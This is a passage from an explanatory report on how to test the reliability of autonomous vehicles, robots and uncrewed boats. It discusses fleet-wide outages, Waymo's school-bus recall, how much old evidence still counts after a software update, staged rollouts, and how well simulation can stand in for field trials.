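A system can also become less reliable while its parts stay the same, because its surroundings can change. Construction, for example, can make a familiar ramp hazardous overnight. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August the company was sending cars to 15 US cities, and that they kept meeting situations they were not prepared to handle.

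Drift detection compares recent data with a reference sample from testing. A program might check whether images have become darker, whether the boat is meeting more small vessels, or whether its classifier has become less certain. Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a program makes 50 independent checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of days.

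A change in the data may be harmless, and the data may look much the same even when something harmful has changed. If fishing crews start marking their nets with buoys that used to mean something else, the boat needs to respond differently to images that have hardly changed. To detect this, the coast guard needs to know what was actually there. It could compare the boat's camera reports with the identity signals that many ships broadcast, although small fishing boats often send none.

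Engineers can look for ageing directly in fleet telemetry, the data that machines send back from service, if they sort failures by the age of the machine as well as by total miles. They can also work a few machines harder than the rest, so that wear shows up in those first. This method gives no early warning of a fault tied to a calendar date, because all the machines reach that date together. Telemetry can also be lost when it matters most, because a machine that loses its radio link may stop reporting.

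A system that learns in the field keeps changing after deployment, so testing has to continue too. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by a University of Maryland laboratory on a 2021 workshop, says that developers have usually avoided such changes by switching learning off before deployment. The report adds that a military contractor's responsibility for performance typically ends when the system is fielded, so the customer has to arrange for someone to keep testing. That tester can repeat a fixed set of scenarios at intervals and restore an earlier version if results get worse, much as after a deliberate software update.

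Human supervisors can also become less attentive during long operation. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. US investigators found that the supervisor of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been looking at a phone.

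A coast guard could test its control room by inserting simulated alerts at unpredictable times and comparing response times in the first and seventh weeks. Airport security agencies similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The test alerts must be about as rare as real ones, because frequent alerts would keep the staff more attentive than usual. But rare alerts provide little data, so the coast guard might need several months to measure a decline.

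### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days. They had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

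Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

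People had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, described the event to Fortune as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. If a company's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, a fleet that sends 30 gets quick answers. If the fleet sends 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car that joins it after ten minutes will wait for five. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many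 remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate its limit.

A similar stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan in what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's servers, which made each car stop where it was as a safety measure. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause when service partly resumed in August, by which time its cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel.

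If the account of the lost connection is right, a precaution that made sense for one car caused trouble in both cities when many cars took it at once. Time can make the problem worse. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

Average failure rates reveal little about the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any day. About 365 cars will be stranded each year, usually one or two at a time. A server fault that stops the whole fleet once every five years adds only 200 a year on average, but it strands all 1,000 cars on the same evening.

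Testers can look for common-cause failures by deliberately breaking shared services. They can cut the server connection to a group of cars on a closed track, send simulated requests to the real remote staff until responses slow down, or simulate an entire fleet in a blackout or flood. After the blackout, Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. According to 凤凰网, a draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope by themselves when communications fail. These measures address events that somebody has already experienced or imagined.

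### What long deployments have shown

Few developers have published how long their machines ran, how often people helped them and why each run ended. One of the most detailed accounts comes from STRANDS, a European project that used mobile robots in offices and a care home. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments in which robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and gave information. It compares these deployments with those of the CoBots, four robots from another project that ran over three years.

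| Deployments | Runs | Total running time | Average run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, 2014 | 36 | 42 days | 28 hours | 7 days |
| STRANDS, 2015 | 7 | 62 days | 214 hours | 28 days |
| CoBots | 3,199 | 53 days | 24 minutes | Not reported |

The CoBots covered 1,006 kilometres, almost nine times as far as the STRANDS robots, so they provide much more evidence about driving along corridors. But because they could not recharge themselves, there is almost no evidence of how they performed on the second day of a run.

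In 2014, most failures in the STRANDS project came from crashes and deadlocks in its own software. The causes changed after the team made that software more robust. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's software and four because of other faults, such as USB drivers, power cables and network problems. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed.

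The robots received a lot of help during these long runs. Hawes and colleagues considered a run over only when a robot failed beyond recovery or needed expert help it had not asked for. A robot could ask passers-by to push it away from an obstacle without ending its run. In the 2015 deployments, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation problems, about three every two hours, and 900 succeeded. The robots also spent only about half of their permitted working hours on tasks. Under a stricter definition of failure, the longest run would have been much shorter than 28 days.

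Another robot, described in *Sobi* (2021), spent 16 days in a trial on a university campus. It moved for 65 hours and covered 67 kilometres. Its errors also came mainly from its developers' own software.

Uncrewed vessels have made longer journeys, but their operators do not appear to have published comparable records of failures and interventions:

- A Chinese vessel of about 100 tonnes completed an autonomous round trip of 4,206 kilometres in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026).
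- The British vessel PIONEER spent more than 100 hours at sea in June 2026 without anyone touching it, but people controlled it remotely, as MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) explains.
- The US Coast Guard used six wind- and solar-powered Saildrones on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026).
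- DARPA designed its ship Defiant to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. After another 1,000 nautical miles of autonomous travel in 2025, engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability.

Some endurance evidence covers only one part of a vessel. In November 2026, the engine maker Everllence announced that one of its engines can run unattended for 1,500 hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Everllence’s 175D Engine Capable of 1,500 Hours of Unmanned Operation* (2026). That would be just long enough for the coast guard's 60-day patrol, which takes 1,440 hours. The coast guard would still need evidence that the boat's cameras, computers and radio can last as long, individually and together.

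## Does old test evidence count after a software update?

Collecting good evidence about a system takes months of operation, but many developers replace its software every few weeks. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every four weeks. Each version then drives 16 million miles, but the zero-failure rule requires 275 million to show that the death rate is no higher than the human rate. Even if nobody dies, one version's record rules out only death rates above 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate.

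Changes in the rate of common events are easier to detect. At Waymo's average rate, a fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles, compared with about 60 for human drivers. If a release doubled the number of injury crashes, the developer would probably notice before the next release, but it probably wouldn't notice a doubling of deaths in that time.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

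An update can also introduce a dangerous fault that doesn't appear in crash statistics. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 made these features dangerous by changing the predictions they relied on about what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a car with this release could stop for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

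- In mid-September, Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet.
- On 22 September, its monitoring recorded the first event that it later traced to the fault.
- In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix in stages.
- On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

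The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. An email in Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, shows that the district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times and that NHTSA asked whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused. Waymo was more cautious in 2026, when it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

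On 12 January 2026, after the school-bus fix, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The NTSB, the US accident investigator, has not yet determined the cause. Because the car had stopped and requested help before it passed the bus, a test that checked only for the original fault could have missed the problem.

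In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while about nine months of school followed the fix. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, a fix that cut monthly incidents by three-quarters would still leave slightly more incidents after it than before. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period, but NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the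 Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### Start again, or keep the old record?

The strictest approach is to start from zero after each update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough. But if a fleet gets a new release every four weeks, no version will drive enough miles to support a claim about deaths. Starting from zero also discards evidence about brakes, sensors and other parts that the update did not change.

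At the other extreme, a developer can count every mile ever driven as evidence for the latest version. Some regulators accept a similar argument. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French law requires a changed railway system to be at least as safe overall as before.

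The old miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. A small doubt can matter a lot. If the old system fails with a known probability *p* each time it has to act, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose the coast guard's boat fails to avoid another vessel once in 10,000 encounters, and an assessor is 99% sure that an update did no harm. The limit is then about one failure in 100 encounters, because the formula allows for a harmful update that makes the boat fail every time. Testing the new version can quickly rule out faults that severe.

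Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who is certain that a new system is better can still be too optimistic about it if they take their beliefs about the old system and revise them using tests of the new one. For example, suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in ten uses. After 100 successful tests, the assessor can be almost sure that it is perfect. Now suppose an update would leave a perfect system perfect and reduce a failure rate of one in ten to one in 1,000. The new system is certainly no worse, but 100 successful tests are only weak evidence that it is perfect, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass them all 90% of the time.

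### How much is the old record worth?

With conservative Bayesian inference, which uses worst-case priors, an assessor can give partial credit for miles driven on the old software. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a new software version as for a new city, with the same results. After 69 million clean miles on the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, or almost five weeks of driving by the example fleet, and one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million, or 42 weeks.

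Strangely, 170 million is more than the 69 million the old version needed by itself. The assessor had been 90% confident that the old version met a very strict safety target, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

In this model, a very long clean record on the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. The record is evidence that the old version was almost perfect, which would make it hard to match, and the assessor's 20% doubt about the update may apply to exactly that case.

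Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*, avoid this effect with a stronger assumption. The assessor must have the same confidence, *φ*, that the update did no harm, however safe the old version really was. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent monitor that, barring a design error, can only make the car safer. Before the new version has driven, even an unlimited clean record on the old one raises the guaranteed confidence in the new one only to *φ*. After that, the clean miles needed for 95% confidence follow from the formula for a single version, with *φ* in place of *θ*, the confidence that the system meets its target. The table again sets the limit at the human death rate and assumes a very long record without a death on the old version.

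| Confidence that the update did no harm | New miles needed without a death | Weeks at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million | 68 |
| 80% | 144 million | 36 |
| 90% | 69 million | 17 |
| 94% | 18 million | 4.5 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Four weeks of driving would raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to only 91.5%. The claim about deaths therefore depends almost entirely on the assessor's opinion of the update.

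A developer's history can inform that opinion. If a company makes 13 releases in a year and none does harm, the formula for a run of successes gives a 14/15, or 93%, chance that the next will also be harmless. If one of the 13 did harm, the chance is 87%. But the developer has to know which releases did harm. It can probably tell for injury crashes, but not for deaths, which are too rare.

The stronger assumption also doesn't fit every update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that developers may change a car to improve its performance, which gives no reason to think it has become safer. For example, developers might retrain a model so that the car hesitates less at junctions.

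*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much old evidence can count after a change, in this case from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that the change did no harm, 1,000 successful scenarios before it counted as much as about 120 after it. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Regression testing of learned components

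Developers can increase their confidence in an update with regression tests. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line and focus their tests on those. But retraining a neural network can change nearly all its learned numbers, so retraining it to detect cyclists better at night might make it worse at detecting pushchairs at noon.

An overall score can hide new failures. Suppose an old model fails on 200 of 10,000 recorded scenes and a retrained one fails on 150. The new model may have fixed 120 failures and introduced 70 others, which researchers call negative flips. The improvement is too large to be chance, but some of the 70 scenes may involve children crossing the road. Testers therefore need to run both versions on the same scenes, list every negative flip and judge how dangerous each one is.

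If engineers add a failed scene to the training data, the new model may simply memorise it, so testers should use variations it has never seen, with different lighting, positions and speeds. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that repairs to machine-learning systems might make the failure rate go up and down rather than steadily reduce it.

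Testing each component separately is also not enough. Waymo's new prediction method might have scored better than the old one on predictions alone, since the fault appeared only when the new method was combined with older features. Tests also need to run long enough. A school-bus test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault, because the car then moved off again.

### Staged release

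In a staged release, a developer installs a new version on a few machines first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast the release can expand. Their method uses the assessor's stated probability that the system has no dangerous fault to calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that will probably be free of mishaps.

If a system has operated without a mishap so far, an assessor who was initially 82% sure that it has no such fault can be 95% confident that it will complete the same amount of operation again without one. An assessor who was initially 92% sure can be equally confident about five times that amount. Suppose a company with 3,000 robotaxis starts by running an update on 50 cars for a week. If its assessor was initially 82% sure, the company can double the total distance driven at each stage, and the update reaches the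 whole fleet in the eighth week. If the assessor was 92% sure, it gets there in the fourth. With a new release every four weeks, the slower rollout would always be overtaken by the next release before it reached the whole fleet.

Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to simple machines in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine. It applies to robotaxis on public roads only for short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade did no harm. A single mishap also removes all the confidence the method has built up.

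The first cars to receive an update may not meet the conditions that trigger a fault. The first school-bus event that Waymo traced to its August release came after the release had reached most of the fleet. If a fault occurs at one stopped bus in 50, a test group that meets 30 stopped buses has a 45% chance of revealing it, while a fleet that meets 300 is almost certain to. In a staged release in July, the cars would meet hardly any school buses, however many cars took part.

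### Shadow running

In shadow running, testers try a new version on real roads by giving it live sensor data and recording its decisions while the old version drives the car. Engineers then examine the cases where the two disagree. If the old version stays stopped for a school bus and the new one would have driven on, engineers can find the fault in the log without putting a child at risk.

Shadow running doesn't show what would have happened if the new version had been driving. Once the new version decides to turn left and the car goes straight on, the sensors no longer show the scene that the new version would have faced. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with runtime monitors: if a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the other outcome in simulation, including how other drivers would have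 reacted, and the result depends on their model. Shadow running is therefore better at finding individual bad decisions than at estimating a crash rate. It also can't test how a remote worker would answer the new software's questions, because those questions are never sent.

Salako and Muhammad also recommend recording the software version with each decision. Without this record, nobody can later work out which miles belong to which version.

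### Rules for updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates. They must identify which vehicles an update is for, check whether it affects any approved system, protect it from tampering and keep records. If an update affects the characteristics that an authority approved, the manufacturer may need an extension or a new approval. The regulation does not specify how much testing to do or how much of the old evidence still counts.

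US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they generally don't need permission to update their software. Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Self-certification let Waymo act quickly, but no regulator had to review the evidence for the fix first.

The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and what harm they might cause. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

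A similar plan for robotaxis might let a company retrain its pedestrian detector if the new version passes a fixed set of regression tests, has no dangerous negative flips and completes a staged release. Changes outside the plan would need a separate review. Regulators would have to define the limits carefully, because Waymo's August release could have looked like a routine improvement to prediction. To catch the fault in that release, the plan would have had to require testing the whole car at a stopped school bus until the bus withdrew its stop arm.

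## When can simulation stand in for field testing?

A company that releases new robotaxi software every four weeks cannot drive each version far enough to learn how often it causes deaths. It can run each version through millions of simulated miles in that time, but those miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator predicts what would happen on the road.

Besides volume and safety, simulation gives testers repeatability, because they can run the same near miss on two software versions and change nothing else. Field tests are also slow by comparison. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes testing a self-driving car at a Californian track, where eight people spent half a day setting up one pedestrian crossing and another half-day completing about 25 runs. At that pace, the 1,294 versions of the crossing that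 the team had simulated would have taken 52 days.

Field tests use real sensors and people, and they include events that nobody modelled. No simulation of the STRANDS office robots would have included the decorator who switched one of them off. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) gives a smaller example, from tests of a unit that decides by itself when to destroy a missile that has strayed off course. The team put the unit in a crewed NASA aircraft instead of a missile and deliberately flew across virtual boundaries, for less than half the usual cost. The unit gave the right commands, and the radio link captured more than 99.99% of the data. The few gaps came when the aircraft banked and blocked its own antenna. A simulation would have shown those gaps only if somebody had modelled the antenna's position on the aircraft.

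### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator can mislead testers in two ways. A system may pass in simulation but fail in reality, which can put a dangerous system on the road, or it may fail only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these errors false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*.

Sensor models are a common source of error in simulation. A simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one, and a simulated camera may leave out the glare of a low sun on wet asphalt. A neural network can respond to differences that people do not notice, so an image that looks convincing to an engineer may still make the car behave differently than it would on the road.

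Other road users are also hard to model. The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic. If the car under test pulls out in front of a recorded driver, that driver does not brake, and the simulator reports a crash that a real driver might have avoided. Engineers can replace the recording with a model of a driver who reacts, but if the model is too cautious, the simulation will miss crashes that would happen on the road.

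Timing matters because a car at 45 miles an hour travels two metres in a tenth of a second. If the software runs faster on an office workstation than on the car's own computer, the simulated car will brake earlier than the real one. The Department of Defense warns that running a simulation faster than real time may also make the results less realistic, because some decision-making software works properly only at normal speed.

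A simulator contains only the faults that somebody put into it. It won't reveal a loose connector or a memory leak in a computer it doesn't represent. The Department of Defense recommends running the system's actual software in the simulation where practical, but buyers may have to negotiate for access to that software.

Failure search can make a simulator's errors more prominent. An algorithm that looks for crashes will also find places where the simulator is wrong, because it scores a crash caused by a physically impossible skid as highly as one caused by a realistic skid.

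Adding detail to a simulation does not always help. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change a car's behaviour, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car only just stops in time. Engineers therefore need to know which errors change the test result, which they can learn by running the same tests in simulation and in reality.

### The same tests in both settings

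Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of the test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, since the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe. The team then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a real car and a dummy.

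When cases that had failed in simulation were run on the track, five of the eight runs were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. When cases that had passed were run, 14 of the 15 runs were safe (93.3%), and the exception was a case the team had already classed as marginal. With so few runs, the long-run share of unsafe runs among cases that failed in simulation could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and the share of safe runs among cases that passed could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%.

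The track results also varied a lot. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because the dummy had to be started by hand when a timer ran out. A single track run is therefore a poor check on a simulator, because a second run might produce a different result.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale car to make many more comparisons. They tested three lane-keeping networks on a small track and on a simulated copy of it while corrupting the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog. Of 285 combinations of network and corruption, 58% had equally severe results in both settings, 27% had worse results on the real track and 15% had worse results in simulation.

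Simulated passes were less reliable than simulated failures. Of the 86 simulated passes that the team followed up on the real track, 61 (71%) also passed there and 25 failed. The published totals imply that about nine in ten simulated failures also failed in reality. For deliberate attacks on the images, by contrast, the simulator overstated the harm in 16 of 36 cases and never understated it.

The team trained a separate version of each network for each setting, one on simulated images and the other on real images. Some of the disagreement in these figures may therefore come from differences between the two versions rather than from the simulator.

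*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same two driving systems throughout, a network that steered from camera images and a system that used lidar and a conventional planner. The researchers drove a small car around obstacles in four settings: pure simulation, fully real tests, a real car that received simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which software adds virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

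| System and course | Real | Mixed reality | Real car, simulated sensors | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
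| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, the results were the same in every setting, so a developer who validated the simulator there would have thought it excellent. On the hard course, the simulator wrongly indicated a problem with one system and made the other look more reliable than it was.

The simulator got some of the car's physics badly wrong. For example, the simulated car's left turns were 45% too tight. But perception seems to have mattered more. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the hard course in reality, as it did in simulation. A real car fed simulated sensor data also did little better than pure simulation at predicting failures. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time, but it needs a real car and enough space to drive it, so it loses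 much of simulation's speed.

Comparisons like these are rare. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of simulator error in 2026, and only eight used pass/fail or disengagement rates as a measure. Most of the 235 tried to make simulators more realistic, which does not show whether the remaining errors would change a test result. The three experiments above used slow or miniature cars without other traffic, so their percentages do not apply to a robotaxi in a city.

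### Learned world models

To make their digital track, Fremont and colleagues recorded hundreds of gigabytes of data and processed tens of thousands of photographs. Developers increasingly use a different kind of simulator called a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded driving to generate what a car's sensors would show next, given what the car does. It can produce realistic scenes without anyone building them by hand.

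*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports encouraging results from tests of six versions of a driving system on two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking. The world model ranked the versions in the same order as tests with real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for braking, where −1 or 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The negative sign presumably means that versions with higher simulated scores made fewer mistakes on the road. But with only six versions, the true strength of the correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.99 for lane changes and 0.1 to 0.98 for braking. A correct ranking also doesn't give the failure rate of any version.

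*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) examines the images more directly, by comparing the plans a driving system made from real camera frames with those it made from the same frames after the simulation's image processing. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. The match is close, but the system makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a 1% disagreement could mean about one different decision a minute.

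This comparison also started from real frames. Once a simulated car leaves the real car's path, no recording shows what it should see or how other drivers should respond. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a learned simulator can match its recordings well and still be wrong in this situation. The problem is worst for crashes, because recorded driving contains very few of them. Realistic images offer little reassurance either. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), summarizes one benchmark as finding that visual quality is not the same as task success.

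A world model can also share errors with the system it tests. If a company trains both on recordings from sunny cities, the car may be unable to drive on snow, and the world model may not reproduce the way snow makes a car slide. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some recordings out of both training sets and using them only to check the world model.

### Combining simulated and field results

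Testers can combine the two kinds of evidence by using simulation results to choose which field tests to run. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated runs. If they had repeated on the real track only the passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have run 42 of the 86 tests and found 21 of the 25 real failures.

Simulation can also make a field estimate more precise. Suppose the coast guard wants to know how close its boat comes to other vessels on average. In 100 encounters at sea, the average closest distance is 120 metres. The coast guard simulates the same 100 encounters and gets 130 metres. It then simulates 10,000 encounters drawn from the same operational profile and gets 140 metres.

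The simulator makes the boat look 10 metres better than it is, but it also shows that the 100 real encounters happened to be harder than usual, by about 10 metres. The coast guard can therefore correct its field result from 120 to 130 metres. Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. In general,

estimate = *F* + *β*(*G*ₐₗₗ − *G*)

where *F* is the average field result, *G* is the average simulated result for the same cases, and *G*ₐₗₗ is the average over the large set of simulated cases. The multiplier *β* allows for real results that change more or less than simulated ones from case to case. It was 1 in the example. The simulator's constant error cancels out because it affects both *G* and *G*ₐₗₗ.

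The gain depends on *c*, the correlation between real and simulated results for the same cases. With a very large number of simulated cases, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of

1 − *c*²

and the number of field runs needed for a given precision falls by the same factor.

| Correlation, *c* | Field runs needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 995 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
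| 0.99 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and field results reduces the number of field runs needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. A roughly accurate simulator therefore replaces much less field testing than one might expect.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested the method on real drives through intersections. They had 138 drives with matching simulations and 781 further simulations, and they estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The correlation was 0.995, which could in principle have cut the field runs a hundredfold. The saving was only sixfold because the team had too few simulations. With *n* paired runs and *k* extra simulated ones, the factor is

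1 − *c*²*k*/(*k* + *n*)

so if *k* equals *n*, even a perfect simulator removes only half the variance.

The correlation was also high partly because the simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives. In a second experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. The team then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the 200 paired runs, and the variance was only 6% lower than with field tests alone.

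Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and does not target rare extremes. For rare failures, there is a simple approximation:

*c*² ≈ (share of real failures that the simulator predicts) × (share of simulated failures that are real)

If both shares are one half, *c* is 0.5 and simulation saves a quarter of the field runs. Cutting the field runs to a fifth requires both shares to be about 90%. When simulated failures were repeated on the track, 62.5% of the runs were unsafe. If that share held generally, even a simulator that predicted every real failure would reduce the field runs by a factor of only 2.7.

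Testers have to measure the correlation between simulated and real failures, which requires some real failures. The coast guard's boat had none in its 14-day trial, so the trial cannot show whether a simulator predicts them. A robotaxi company could use the method for the average gap to other cars, or perhaps for minor crashes, but hardly for deaths, which are too rare.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that testers with few real runs can set *β* too optimistically, which makes their stated error range miss the true value too often. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method to real and simulated results from different cases. This could help after a software update, when a developer has road data for the old version and only simulations of the new one. The developer would still need to show that the old data predict how the new version behaves.

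### Accepting a simulator for a stated use

The 2026 UN rules on automated driving require credible simulators as well as track and road tests. The UN had already set out how to assess a simulator in earlier guidelines on testing automated vehicles. They cover five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulator can do and what risks come with using it;
- accuracy, or how closely it reproduces measured data;
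- correctness of its data and algorithms;
- usability, including the training and experience of the people who run it;
- fitness for purpose, given the driving system and its operational design domain.

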